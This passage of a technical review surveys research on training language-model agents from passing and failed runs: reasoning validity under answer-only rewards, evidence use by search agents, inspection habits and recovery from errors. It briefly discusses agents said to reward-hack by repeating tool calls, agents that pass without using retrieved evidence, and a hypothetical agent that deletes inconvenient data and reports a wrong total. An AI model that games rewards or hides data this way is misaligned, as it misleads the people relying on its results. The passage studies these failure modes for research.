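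$$\text{CoT-Pass@}K = 1 - \binom{G-D}{K}\bigg/\binom{G}{K}.$$

Chain of thought (CoT) is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Suppose four of eight attempts have the right answer, but only one of those four has sound reasoning. Pass@2, which counts all four, is 1 − 6/28, or 79%, while CoT-Pass@2, which counts only the one with sound reasoning, is 1 − 21/28, or 25%.

The difference between a correct answer and valid reasoning matters most when a model makes many attempts. Answers in the AIME competition are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed at random 1,024 times would get the right answer at least once on 64% of problems. Models guess better than that. On one AIME problem about a rhombus, the untrained model assumed the shape was a square and misplaced the point where its diagonals cross, yet got the correct answer, 480.

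Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded only final answers. The base model caught up on Pass@K after enough attempts, which would suggest that training had added no new ability. But the trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K for AIME 2024 and 2025, even at 1,024 attempts. This gap was much smaller on two easier benchmarks and absent on a third, which contains many physics problems. A smaller model that had already learned from a stronger model's reasoning also showed no clear gain in mathematics at high $K$.

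Their explanation reduces to the earlier formula for verifier errors, with the answer check as an imperfect verifier of reasoning. Let $\alpha$ be the chance that sound reasoning ends in a correct answer and $\beta$ the chance that unsound reasoning does, so that $J = \alpha - \beta$. If $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, training makes sound reasoning steadily more common, even though nobody checks the reasoning itself. On the hardest iGSM problems, the counts give an $\alpha$ of 0.94 and a $\beta$ of 0.32, so the signal would be 62% as strong as that from a perfect check of the steps.

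Answer checks also stop providing a training signal early. After 400 training steps, the model answered most of its training questions correctly almost every time, which left no difference in reward to learn from. Yet for the median question, only about 70% of the correct answers came with sound reasoning. Further training with answer checks on those questions could not remove the unsound reasoning behind the other 30%.

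The main objection to these results is that an eight-billion-parameter language model judged the reasoning. Wen and colleagues ran it three times on each solution and reported the results under lenient, majority and strict voting, but three votes from one model can repeat the same mistakes. They checked some verdicts by hand, but the checks they describe focus on correct answers whose reasoning the judge had rejected. The judge would make the opposite error, accepting bad reasoning, if the trained model had merely learned to write more convincing solutions. *Local Coherence or Global Validity?* (2025) is more cautious about a similar finding. It reports that reinforcement learning made steps more coherent according to a model judge, but warns that coherent steps do not necessarily make a valid solution.

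Wen and colleagues also have evidence that depends less on the judge. They fine-tuned the original model on reasoning sampled at different stages of reinforcement learning. Reasoning from later stages produced better models, and training on the final model's reasoning nearly reproduced its accuracy. Among samples that the judge had marked as flawed, those from later stages also produced better models. The text had improved in some way, even if the judge's labels captured the improvement poorly.

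Rewarding correct answers has had mixed effects on reasoning that a program can check. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*, trained models from scratch to find paths through mazes. Each model writes a log of A*, a standard search algorithm, before giving a path, and a program replays the log to check whether every step was legal. After GRPO with a reward for correct paths, the accuracy of a model trained on loop-free mazes rose from 79.9% to 89.6%, and the share of its correct paths with a valid log rose slightly, from 97.1% to 98.2%. The accuracy of a model trained on mazes with randomly placed walls rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of its correct paths with a valid log fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. As a share of all this model's attempts, correct paths with valid logs fell from about 46% to 39%.

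The second result contradicts the prediction that sound reasoning always becomes more common, unless invalid logs were already as likely as valid ones to end in a correct path. Alternatively, invalid logs may have ended in a correct path less often on average, while one kind did so especially often, like the hard-coded script in the refunds task.

A model's answer may depend little on its reasoning, whether or not that reasoning is valid. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, cut a model's reasoning off at successive points and measured how much the probability of its final answer changed. If an early cut doesn't change the probability, the model did not need the rest of the reasoning. They trained a three-billion-parameter model on each of 40 puzzle-like tasks, using rewards based on its answers. The answer's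 dependence on the reasoning fell on 19 of them and ended close to zero on 18.

Yu and colleagues then trained the same model to answer without reasoning. On tasks where the reasoning had been both unused and too vague for another model to follow, answering directly worked about as well as reasoning first. On the other tasks, models that reasoned did 18 percentage points better. This may reconcile the favourable and unfavourable findings. Answer rewards can improve reasoning when a model needs it to get the answer, as in competition mathematics, but they put little pressure on the reasoning when the model can answer without it.

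### Form and content

A model trained on reasoning might learn either the facts and calculations or the way the steps fit together. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) separated the two by damaging 4,618 long, correctly answered solutions from a reasoning model. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on each damaged version, and on an equal number of solutions with wrong answers. The table shows average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks.

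| Training data | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 56.7% |
| Correct solutions | 66.3% |
| Solutions with wrong answers | 63.1% |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits replaced | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced | 2.7% |
| All phrases such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| 67% of steps shuffled | 57.2% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, final write-up kept | 49.5% |
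| All steps replaced with steps from other solutions | 44.5% |

Models trained on solutions with wrong answers scored 3.2 points lower than models trained on correct ones, which Li, Cao and colleagues describe as a small loss. The loss is a third of the gain from training on correct solutions, though most of it comes from three problems on the 30-problem AIME. Shuffling the steps in the training solutions removed the whole gain. Models trained on shuffled steps still wrote long solutions full of phrases such as "alternatively", but more than 92% of their responses began by reconsidering something not yet written.

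An answer check would have selected the wrong training data here. The shuffled solutions kept their correct final write-ups, so all of them would pass, but the model trained on them did not improve. The check would reject every solution with a wrong answer, even though training on those raised accuracy by 6.4 points. Real teachers don't shuffle their steps, so the comparison shows what an answer check can miss but not how often it selects the wrong data.

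The tolerance for wrong content has limits. The student model could already do arithmetic, so it learned little from the false sums in its training data, and a solution with a wrong answer may contain mostly correct steps. Accuracy collapsed when every digit was random.

The maze experiments seem to go further, since even unrelated text was useful. Valmeekam and colleagues paired each maze and its correct path with the search log of another maze. The table shows the share of correct paths on the type of maze used in training and on an unfamiliar, cave-like type.

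| Training mazes | Logs in the training set | Same type | Cave-like type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop-free | None | 10.0% | 0.1% |
| Loop-free | Matching | 79.9% | 0.0% |
| Loop-free | From other mazes | 83.3% | 11.7% |
| Random walls | Matching | 56.2% | 62.1% |
| Random walls | From other mazes | 89.1% | 95.4% |

Logs from other mazes worked at least as well as matching ones, and far better than no logs. As the share of logs from other mazes grew, accuracy first fell and then recovered. Valmeekam and colleagues conclude that the consistency of the logs matters more than their meaning.

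This conflicts with both other experiments. On iGSM, unrelated solutions did slightly worse than none, and in competition mathematics, steps from other solutions left the model worse than before training. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that the results differ because the tasks are hard in different ways. An unfamiliar maze has a new layout on a grid of the same size, but a harder iGSM problem needs a longer chain of calculations, each depending on the one before. A model can do a limited number of dependent calculations before it has to write something down, and from then on the content of the text matters. The steep fall in accuracy on longer iGSM problems fits this account.

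Difficulty alone does not explain why unrelated logs raised accuracy from 10.0% to 83.3%. Puduppully and colleagues cite experiments in which meaningless filler tokens helped models with tasks they could compute in parallel, and the same effect might occur with mazes. They did not test either idea on mazes, so both remain hypotheses.

In both the maze and iGSM experiments, correct answers were less likely to come with valid reasoning on harder problems. On loop-free mazes as hard as those in training, 87.9% of a model's correct paths had valid logs, compared with 51.8% on the hardest mazes.

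### What a passing answer says about the text

How much a correct answer reveals about the reasoning depends on how easily unsound reasoning reaches it and how often the model reasons soundly. With $\alpha$ and $\beta$ as before, and $p$ for the share of all attempts with sound reasoning, the share of passing solutions with sound reasoning is

$$\frac{p\,\alpha}{p\,\alpha + (1-p)\,\beta}.$$

Suppose sound attempts pass with probability $\alpha = 0.95$ and, because the answer is hard to guess, unsound attempts pass with probability $\beta = 0.02$. If half of the attempts are sound, 98% of those that pass are sound. If only a tenth are sound, 84% of those that pass are. With four options and blind guessing, $\beta$ is 0.25, and these figures fall to 79% and 30%.

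A curator can trust passes most on open-ended questions that the model usually answers correctly. A pass rate near 25% on a four-option question is not evidence of ability, because random guessing would produce the same rate. Removing the options makes lucky passes rarer, as long as a verifier can still check the answer. Rare passes on very hard problems are also suspect, although they are often the ones a developer most wants to keep.

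Checking an answer cannot show whether the model used the reasoning it wrote, whether the steps were necessary, or whether a student model can learn from their order. Li, Zhao and colleagues therefore treat correctness and the quality of reasoning as separate claims about a dataset, each needing its own evidence. Some arithmetic errors in the reasoning may do little harm to a capable student, so checking every step may not be worthwhile if only the student's answers matter. Checking steps is easier to justify when people will rely on the explanations, or when the student must solve longer problems than those it trained on.

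## Successful agent runs that teach little

Every step in an agent's passing run can be valid yet of little use on the next task. In the direct fix described earlier for the refunds task, for example, a strong model guesses the cause of the crash and never opens the data.

A weaker model might reinstall Python, rewrite the script twice and print the same file five times before fixing the comma. This run would also pass, and SFT would train the student to reproduce the unnecessary steps along with the fix.

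Search agents can also pass with runs that teach the student little. If a single lookup answers the question, the student gets no practice in planning a search or comparing sources. An agent that could answer without searching can run a search, make no use of the results and still pass.

### Correct answers without supporting evidence

Models can answer many search questions from memory. *Think Big, Search Small* (2026) tested models on 3,869 questions from search benchmarks without letting them look anything up. DeepSeek gave the exact answer to 36.65% of the questions, and Qwen3-32B to 18.58%.

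Search helps much more on some benchmarks than on others. *Fathom-DeepResearch* (Singh, Singh and Moturi, 2025) reports that search raised the score of OpenAI's o3 model from 49.4% to 96.0% on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, but only from 48.9% to 51.2% on MuSiQue, where each question combines several facts. The paper also notes that models can often answer questions in common training sets, such as HotpotQA, from memory or after very few searches.

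A model that already knows an answer may still read what it retrieves, so these figures do not show how often agents ignore evidence. *AWM* (2026) gives more direct evidence from agents that take notes while answering questions about long documents. In 77 of 500 runs, the answer was correct even though the notes did not contain enough information to support it. These runs made up at least a third of those with correct answers. When the notes were empty, only 14 of the 500 answers earned any credit, so guessing alone probably explains few of the 77. Whatever the cause, a student model trained on these runs would copy notes that leave out important facts.

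In *Beyond Correctness*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) checked whether search agents use the text they retrieve. They used a language model to judge whether the agent's next thought after each retrieved passage drew on that passage. The table shows results on HotpotQA for agents with seven billion parameters, all trained mainly on answer correctness.

| Agent | Exactly correct answers | Thoughts that use the retrieved text |
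|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.3% | 56.4% |
| Search-R1 with an added reward for format | 43.6% | 23.6% |
| ReSearch | 43.5% | 56.7% |
| DeSA | 42.4% | 16.0% |

The agents' accuracy differs by about one point, so an answer check would barely distinguish them, even though their use of evidence differs more than threefold. These scores include runs with wrong answers, so they do not show what share of passing runs ignore the evidence.

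A low score can also mean that an agent read the evidence but wrote nothing about it. In one example, an agent searched for the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics, wrote that it needed to find out who that was, and then answered "Wilhelm Röntgen". The answer is correct and may have come from the search results, but the agent wrote no step from the evidence to the answer for a student to copy.

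### Four teachers on the same tasks

The best evidence that passing runs differ in what they teach comes from command-line tasks. Yang and colleagues, whose comparison of four teachers appeared earlier, built these tasks with a pipeline called Terminal-Lego, which starts from Stack Overflow questions that have an accepted answer. Claude Opus 4.6 turned each question into an instruction, a set of files, a reference solution and tests. Yang and colleagues kept a task only if its reference solution passed the tests in a fresh environment, which left 15,389 of 36,846 candidates.

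The training runs came from about 8,100 tasks that all four teachers had solved. All the teachers and students used the same simple interface to a single terminal. The table gives Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores for the teachers and their students, which had 8 or 32 billion parameters. Before training, the students scored 2.5% and 3.4%.

| Teacher | Teacher's score | Average turns per run | 8B student | 32B student |
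|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.4% | 3.8 | 5.6% | 15.5% |
| GLM-5 | 56.2% | 5.4 | 8.6% | 19.5% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 52.5% | 6.7 | 8.6% | 17.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 39.3% | 7.3 | 10.5% | 20.6% |

The students trained on Claude's runs were the weakest, but training on those runs still raised the larger student's score by 12 points, so the gain was small only compared with those from other teachers' runs.

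Some of the gaps are also small. One benchmark task is worth 1.1 points, so the larger students of DeepSeek and GLM-5 differ by only one task. Each score is an average of three trials, and two equally good students could differ by two or three points by chance. The five-point gap between the students of Claude and DeepSeek is more convincing.

Yang and colleagues attribute the gap to how often the teachers inspected their surroundings. Claude tended to act directly, while DeepSeek often listed folders, read files and checked the results of its commands. Other explanations are possible. The comparison matched the number of runs but not the amount of text, and DeepSeek's runs had almost twice as many turns to learn from. Claude had also written the tasks, which may have helped it solve them without looking around.

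DeepSeek's runs were also harder for the larger student to imitate. At the end of training, the average loss (the quantity that SFT reduces) was 0.183 on DeepSeek's runs and between 0.063 and 0.070 on the others. Yang and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek's habits differed more from the student's, which gave the student more to learn. But being hard to imitate is not enough to make a run useful, because random text would be even harder to imitate.

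### The Targeted Observation Ratio

To measure inspection, Yang and colleagues divide commands into observations, such as listing a folder or printing a file, and actions, such as editing a file or running a script. Their Targeted Observation Ratio (TOR) is the share of actions that follow an observation of a related file or folder:

$$\text{TOR} = \frac{|\{a \in \mathcal{A} : \exists\, o \in \mathcal{O},\ o \prec a \ \text{and}\ \text{align}(o, a)\}|}{|\mathcal{A}|}.$$

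Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of actions in a run and $\mathcal{O}$ is the set of observations. The expression $o \prec a$ means that observation $o$ came before action $a$, and $\text{align}(o, a)$ means that the path of $o$ matches, contains or is directly related to the path of $a$. The following run on the refunds task has four actions.

| Step | Command | Type | Earlier observation of a related path? |
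|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run `total.py`, which crashes | Action | No |
| 2 | Print `total.py` | Observation | |
| 3 | Edit `total.py` | Action | Yes, step 2 |
| 4 | Run `total.py` again | Action | Yes, step 2 |
| 5 | Write a note to `reports/summary.txt` | Action | No |
| 6 | Print `reports/summary.txt` | Observation | |

Two of the four actions have support, so the TOR is 50%. If the agent had printed the script before first running it, the TOR would be 75%.

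The ratio leaves out some useful behaviour. Running the script in step 1 revealed the crash, but it counts as an unsupported action. Printing the note in step 6 is a sensible check, but it adds nothing to the ratio because no action follows it. In DeepSeek's runs, 48.0% of the turns that combined observations with actions had observations only after the actions, and 30.1% had them only before. TOR therefore doesn't directly count much of the checking that Yang and colleagues consider valuable. They also acknowledge that TOR cannot show whether an observation was necessary for the action that followed.

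The average TOR was 2.5% for Claude, 6.5% for Qwen3.5-Plus, 7.3% for GLM-5 and 13.4% for DeepSeek. The larger students' scores follow the same order. But with only four teachers, many other differences between them could produce this pattern, so the stronger tests keep the teacher fixed.

### Testing whether students learn to look

Yang and colleagues had DeepSeek attempt about 1,100 hard tasks five times each. They then selected three sets of its successful runs on the same tasks, one with high TOR, one with low TOR and one at random. The larger student scored 14.6% after training on the high-TOR set, 11.8% after the low-TOR set and 13.8% after the random set. The smaller student scored 7.5%, 5.6% and 7.1%, respectively.

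The gap between the high and low sets is only two or three benchmark tasks, and their average ratios were close, at 14.3% and 11.1%. This result supports the explanation but would be weak evidence on its own.

Masking had a larger effect. Yang and colleagues left DeepSeek's trajectories intact but removed the training loss from turns that contained only observations. The students still had those commands and their results in context but were not trained to produce the commands. The larger student's score fell from 20.6% to 13.8%, and the smaller student's from 10.5% to 3.8%.

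This masking also reduced the average number of trained turns from 7.3 to 4.4, so there was less to learn from. A fairer test masked equal numbers of different kinds of observation, leaving 6.5 turns in each case.

| Observations masked | 32B student |
|---|---|
| None | 20.6% |
| Half of the targeted observations | 17.2% |
| The same number of untargeted observations | 19.7% |
| The same number chosen at random | 19.1% |

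Masking targeted observations did the most harm, as the explanation predicts, but the difference from masking untargeted ones is again only about two tasks.

Yang and colleagues also told Claude to inspect its surroundings thoroughly before changing anything, then collected new runs on the same 8,100 tasks. Claude's TOR rose from 2.5% to 6.6%, and the larger student's score rose by about four points to 19.5%, matching GLM-5's student. The instruction may have changed other aspects of the runs as well, but the result rules out the idea that students learned less from Claude's runs simply because Claude wrote them. The instruction also raised Claude's own success rate on the full set of tasks from 88.7% to 95.4%.

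If students learn habits of inspection, failed runs should also have some value. Yang and colleagues trained both students on 2,500 of DeepSeek's failed runs, which had an average TOR of 14.1%. The larger student scored 16.1%, about the same as the student trained on 8,100 of Claude's passing runs. The difference of less than one task does not show that the failed runs were better, but training on them worked about as well with less than a third as many runs.

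The smaller student scored only 3.5% after training on the failures, one point higher than before. It may not have been able to separate useful habits from mistakes. Even for the larger student, DeepSeek's passing runs were probably better material, since training on 1,700 of them led to a score of 19.1% in another test. This comparison is rough because the tasks differed. The next section covers other experiments that compare successful and failed runs more directly.

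### Whether recovery from errors is the missing ingredient

Runs in which an agent makes a mistake and recovers might be the most useful. Yang and colleagues found no sign of this, but *CUA-Recovery* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found large benefits from such runs. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (Dang, Just and Jia, 2026) varied how much of each run a student model copied and found that the later parts helped up to a point.

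| Study | Runs compared | Text the student copied | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Longest and shortest successes on the same tasks | The teacher's commands, including mistakes | 12.7% for the longest, 13.9% for the shortest |
| Hu and colleagues | Recoveries and plain successes, with equal amounts of text | Only the part after the mistake, in recovery runs | 24.5% for recoveries, 13.8% for plain successes |
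| Dang and colleagues | The same runs, cut off after about 4,000 or 16,000 tokens | Everything before the cut | 78 successful attempts with the early cut, 110 with the late one |

Yang and colleagues used the longest successes as a stand-in for runs with more recovery. These averaged 3.8 turns with errors, against 2.7 in the shortest successes. The students' scores differed by only one task, so the comparison gives no reason to prefer longer runs. It is only weak evidence about the value of recovery itself, because both sets contained recoveries.

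In a second test, Yang and colleagues kept only the 1,700 tasks on which no teacher's run had produced an error message. The larger student trained on DeepSeek's runs still scored 19.1%, while the one trained on Claude's scored 10.5%. The gap was wider than on the full set, so recovery from visible errors cannot explain why DeepSeek was the better teacher.

Hu and colleagues studied agents that operate a computer through screenshots, a mouse, a keyboard and a command line. They joined existing tasks into long workflows in which later steps depend on earlier results. Because they recorded the correct value at every step, they could trace each failure to the action that caused it. In one case, an agent had to place a user's usual restaurant order but failed to open the order history at step 3. The mistake became obvious only at step 43, when the agent wrongly reported that it had finished.

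Across 619 failed runs, errors became visible a median of 17 steps after their cause. Errors in planning or reading the screen caused 57.3% of the failures, while errors in carrying out an action, such as misplaced clicks, caused 19.1%.

To create training data, Hu and colleagues stopped failed runs at or after the mistake and had Qwen3.5-35B-A3B continue them with a hint about what had gone wrong. If it failed repeatedly, they gave it more detailed hints, and finally turned to a stronger teacher. They kept a continuation only if it passed the verifier, and they removed the hint from the training example. This produced CUA-Recovery-Train, a set of 8,577 trajectories averaging 60 steps. Training on it reduces

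$$-\log \pi_\theta(r^* \mid l, H_c),$$

where $l$ is the instruction, $H_c$ the history that contains the mistake, and $r^*$ the successful continuation. The student reads the mistake but learns to produce only the repair.

Hu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on these recoveries, and on plain successes from the same workflows with the same number of tokens. In the table, an inherited failure is a failed run that the model takes over partway through without a warning. The last three columns count a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

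| Training data | Errors noticed in inherited failures | Inherited failures repaired | MyPCBench tasks solved | Odysseys tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.9% | 0.2% | 9.2% | 24.1% |
| Plain successes | 23.6% | 0.3% | 13.8% | 28.4% |
| Recoveries | 35.2% | 1.9% | 24.5% | 34.9% |

The two benchmarks start from a clean state and have 184 and 200 tasks, so the recovery runs helped the model solve about 20 more tasks on the first and 13 more on the second. Hu and colleagues built the workflows from MyPCBench tasks, but Odysseys uses live websites outside that environment, which means the gain extended beyond familiar applications.

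The model still fully repaired very few inherited failures. Its larger gains on fresh tasks may come from a habit of checking earlier work, which ordinary successful runs rarely demonstrate. Even strong agents rarely have this habit. Kimi-K3 solved 66.9% of the MyPCBench tasks within three attempts, but when it resumed its own failed runs on the longer workflows, it noticed at most 18.5% of the errors.

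Dang and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model on 59,407 completed runs by DeepSeek-V3.2. They selected runs for completeness and did not report checking that each one had passed a test. They trained four versions of the model, using roughly the first 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens of each run. Each version then made eight attempts at every task in an earlier edition of Terminal-Bench.

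| Tokens kept per run | Successful attempts | With an error on the way | Without an error | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 78 | 61 | 17 | 10 hours |
| 8,000 | 97 | 72 | 25 | 22 hours |
| 12,000 | 111 | 82 | 29 | 35 hours |
| 16,000 | 110 | 83 | 27 | 51 hours |

Dang and colleagues conclude that the later parts of a run teach persistence and recovery. The number of successes that came after an error rose from 61 to 83. But error-free successes rose proportionally more, so the share of successes that came after an error fell slightly, from 78% to 75%. Longer training examples seem to have made the model better overall. When they classified successes on 36 tasks by hand, the share involving recovery rose from 39% to 44%, so the result also depends on how one defines recovery.

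Persistence helped the model on one task and hurt it on another. The first task was to modernise an old Fortran program whose build has to fail before the agent can repair it. The model succeeded in two of eight attempts with the shortest training examples and seven with the longest. On a web-scraping task, its successes fell from eight with 8,000 tokens to five with 16,000. In several of the failures, it wrote a working script, then broke it while correcting a minor formatting issue.

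These studies probably disagree largely because they examined different kinds of error. Yang and colleagues counted error messages, which include many trivial slips, while Hu and colleagues collected mostly wrong decisions whose effects appeared later. There is almost nothing to learn from a run in which the agent mistypes a filename, reads "No such file" and types it again. If the agent instead adds up last year's refunds by mistake, notices that the dates are wrong and finds the right file, the run demonstrates a check that other tasks also need.

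Whether the student is trained on the mistake itself may also matter. In Terminal-Lego, the student learns to produce the teacher's failed commands as well as the repair, whereas Hu and colleagues excluded the inherited mistake from the loss. No experiment separates the effect of this choice from the effect of the kind of error. The results therefore support collecting repairs of consequential mistakes, but not favouring runs merely because they contain more errors.

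### Tool calls under a correctness-only reward

Reinforcement learning has a similar problem. GRPO gives every step of a passing run the same advantage, so it reinforces pointless repeated searches along with the useful ones.

Singh and colleagues report that in long search tasks, an agent rewarded only for its final answer first learns the required format and basic tool use. Its tool use can then increase sharply, and it repeats identical calls while its accuracy declines. They call this reward hacking, but the reward during training also falls. An agent exploiting the reward should collect more of it, so unstable training seems a better explanation.

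Their experiments support this interpretation. They trained a four-billion-parameter agent with GRPO and with a modified version, RAPO, using the same reward for correct answers and format. RAPO drops questions the agent has almost mastered, strengthens updates when few groups of attempts contain both successes and failures, and adds an earlier success to groups in which every attempt fails. The average response was 9,000 tokens long with GRPO and 5,000 with RAPO. RAPO also scored higher on all four search benchmarks, including WebWalker, where it reached 39.0% compared with 33.8% for GRPO. A correctness reward can therefore allow repetitive calls, but it does not make them inevitable.

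Long runs are not always wasteful either. In a later training stage, Singh and colleagues compared the plain reward with one that also scored individual tool calls, a type of remedy discussed later. The agent trained with the plain reward wrote 5,500 tokens on average and scored 58.2% on FRAMES, a benchmark of questions that combine several sources. The agent trained with the tool-call reward wrote 14,500 tokens on average and scored 64.8%.

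Correctness-only training can also produce agents that search too little. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) describes an agent that made fewer tool calls as GRPO training progressed. It learned to find an answer from the last few clues in a question without checking it against the others, and it cited fewer web pages than before reinforcement learning. If a question asks for a physicist who was born in Vienna, taught in Graz and won a particular prize, such an agent might search only for the prize. Its answer would be correct whenever the prize had a single winner, and checking the other clues would earn it no extra reward.

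*Proof-of-Use* (2025) reports that agents came to rely on a narrow set of tools and made calls whose results had no effect on their reasoning. Counting tool calls would not reveal the second problem, because an agent can make many varied searches and ignore all the results. Detecting it requires comparing the retrieved text with what the agent does next.

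## What happens when failed runs are kept

A correctness gate discards failed runs that might teach a student more than some of the passing runs it keeps. In the refunds task, if a run fails only because the agent saved the total in the wrong place, most of it is worth copying. But a run also fails if the agent deletes the refund that Python cannot read and reports a total that is too low, and a student that imitates that run learns to delete inconvenient data.

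The verdict is the same for these two kinds of failure, so several research groups have trained students with and without failed runs to see which kind matters more. In the three most direct tests, keeping the failed runs did no measurable harm, and in two of them the students seemed to do better. However, the training sets also differed in size, difficulty or both.

### Searches that end in a wrong answer

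In *OpenResearcher*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared correct and incorrect runs by a search agent. They built a search engine over 15 million stored documents and had GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, try about 6,000 hard questions 16 times each. They removed runs that exceeded the length limit, contained malformed tool calls or never reached an answer. That left about 97,000 runs, of which 56.7% ended in the right answer.

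They then fine-tuned a 30-billion-parameter student model on different selections of these runs, keeping all other settings the same. They tested each version on BrowseComp-Plus, a set of 830 search questions with its own fixed collection of documents.

| Runs used for training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Correct only | 54.81% |
| Incorrect only | 55.06% |
| Mixed | 54.46% |

Nvidia's Nemotron-3-Nano, the comparison model, scored 20.8%. Training only on runs that ended in wrong answers therefore gave the same gain of about 34 points as training on correct ones. The three students' scores differ by at most five questions out of 830. With that many questions, each score has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so a real difference of three or four points could have gone undetected, though even that would be small compared with the total gain.

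Failed runs contained 71.7 tool calls on average, and the wrong answer came only at the end. Li, Jiang and colleagues argue that a student model can still learn from the rest of the run how to structure a search, order its tool calls and inspect evidence.

But the failed runs were also longer. Successful runs averaged only 38.4 tool calls, and most of the difference came from extra searches in the failed runs. The correct-only set had about 55,000 runs. Li, Jiang and colleagues do not give the sizes of the other two sets, but if the incorrect-only set included all 42,000 or so failures, it contained about 40% more tool calls than the correct-only set.

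The failures also came from harder questions. The teacher solved 79.2% of the questions at least once in 16 attempts. It never solved the other 20.8%, so the correct-only student was never trained on them. If all 16 runs on each of these unsolved questions were kept, they supplied almost half of all the failures. The teacher solved about 30% of the questions almost every time, so these contributed very little to the incorrect-only set.

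So wrong answers may well harm a student while harder questions and longer searches help it, and the two effects could cancel out. A better test would match each failed run with a successful run of similar length on the same question. The published trajectories should contain many such pairs, because the teacher had both successful and failed attempts on a large share of the questions.

Another experiment in *OpenResearcher* had a much larger effect. Li, Jiang and colleagues had added documents to the search engine to supply the evidence for the answers, and in this experiment they removed them. The teacher still answered correctly in 43.8% of its runs, down from 56.9%, but a student trained on the new runs scored 6.35%. Their standard recipe keeps only correct runs, so this student probably learned from right answers that the teacher had reached without the evidence. For a search agent,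 whether the search could succeed seems to matter far more than whether the final answer was right.

### How much of the gain comes from volume

Pi and colleagues reported the largest benefit from keeping failed runs when they trained Nemotron-Terminal, a family of models for command-line work. DeepSeek-V3.2 was the teacher, and language models wrote the tasks and their tests. The scores below are for an eight-billion-parameter student that scored 2.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.0 before training.

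| Runs used for training | Number of runs | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 264,207 | 12.4% ± 2.3 |
| Completed | 104,603 | 6.7% ± 2.2 |
| Passed the tests | 83,448 | 5.1% ± 2.1 |

The first and last rows differ by six or seven of the benchmark's 89 tasks. If the ± values are standard errors, the difference is about 2.4 times its standard error, so it is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

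Pi and colleagues suggest that failed runs expose the student to realistic errors and recoveries. Their results are stronger evidence about unfinished runs than about wrong ones. Removing the unfinished runs cut about 160,000 examples and lowered the score by 5.7 points. Keeping only passing runs cut about 21,000 more and lowered the score by another 1.7 points, which is less than the uncertainty on either score. Li, Jiang and colleagues had removed unfinished runs before their comparison began, so the two experiments mostly tested different things.

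The difference in data volume is the obvious alternative explanation. The unfiltered set was 3.2 times as large as the set of passing runs, and each student went through its data twice, so the unfiltered student also received about three times as many updates. Pi and colleagues measured the effect of volume by training on 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 100% of their synthetic data, and scores rose with the amount. But the passing runs make up 32% of the full set, and they tested no amount between 10% and 100%.

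*Large-Scale Terminal Agentic Trajectory Generation from Dockerized Environments* (2026) provides a finer measurement, using only verified runs. The score on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench rose from 28 with 8,000 runs to 32 with 32,000 and 35 with 50,000, or about 2.7 points per doubling. At that rate, the extra volume in Pi and colleagues' unfiltered set would account for about four of the seven points. This estimate is rough because the benchmark and training data were different.

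Another result from Pi and colleagues suggests that volume is not the whole explanation. A language model produced the two parts of their synthetic data, one by adapting existing problems into terminal tasks and the other by inventing tasks that combine several skills from a list, such as parsing files and managing processes.

| Unfiltered runs | Number of runs | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
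| Adapted problems | 124,366 | 6.2% ± 1.9 |
| Skill-based tasks | 139,841 | 12.4% ± 2.4 |
| Both | 264,207 | 12.4% ± 2.3 |

Adding 124,000 runs on adapted problems to the skill-based runs did not raise the average score. Training on the adapted-problem runs alone did no better than training on the filtered sets, even though every failure was kept. The kind of task therefore mattered at least as much as the number of runs. If the filter removed more of the skill-based runs, the student would have lost its most useful tasks, whether or not it could learn anything from the failures themselves.

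The skill-based runs do not help in every setting, either. *Recursive Synthesis for Long-Horizon Terminal Tasks* (2026) compared several public datasets using the same amount of training material from each, and the skill-based runs lowered another student's score on Terminal-Bench 2.0 by 1.5 points. The paper's explanation is that their format transfers poorly to full terminal sessions.

Pi and colleagues also tried removing unfinished runs from a separate collection of mathematics, coding and software-repair problems, which had no tests. The score fell from 9.7% to 8.1%, a difference within the uncertainty. Unfinished runs are evidently not useful everywhere. On the mathematics problems alone, the score rose from 5.4% to 7.2% when they were removed, and on the coding problems the filter removed 37% of the runs but changed the score by only 0.2 points.

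Search agents may depend less on the number of training runs. *Explore Before Committing* (2026) reports that training on a filtered set of 10,000 runs worked as well on one search benchmark as training on the full set of 80,000. If that holds more widely, the unknown set sizes in *OpenResearcher* matter less than the difference in difficulty.

### An equal-volume test with a doubtful verifier

In *Terminal-World*, Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) included the comparison that Pi and colleagues' experiment lacks. They generated 5,723 terminal tasks from agent skills, which are written guides to particular kinds of work. DeepSeek-V3.2 attempted each task once with step-by-step guidance, which they removed before training. About 2,300 runs passed. The table gives Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores for two student models.

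| Training data | Number of runs | 8B student | 14B student |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 5,700 | 15.7% | 21.3% |
| A smaller set | 2,300 | 12.4% | 18.0% |
| Passing runs only | 2,300 | 10.1% | 15.7% |
| All runs, with failures penalised | 5,700 | 9.0% | 14.6% |

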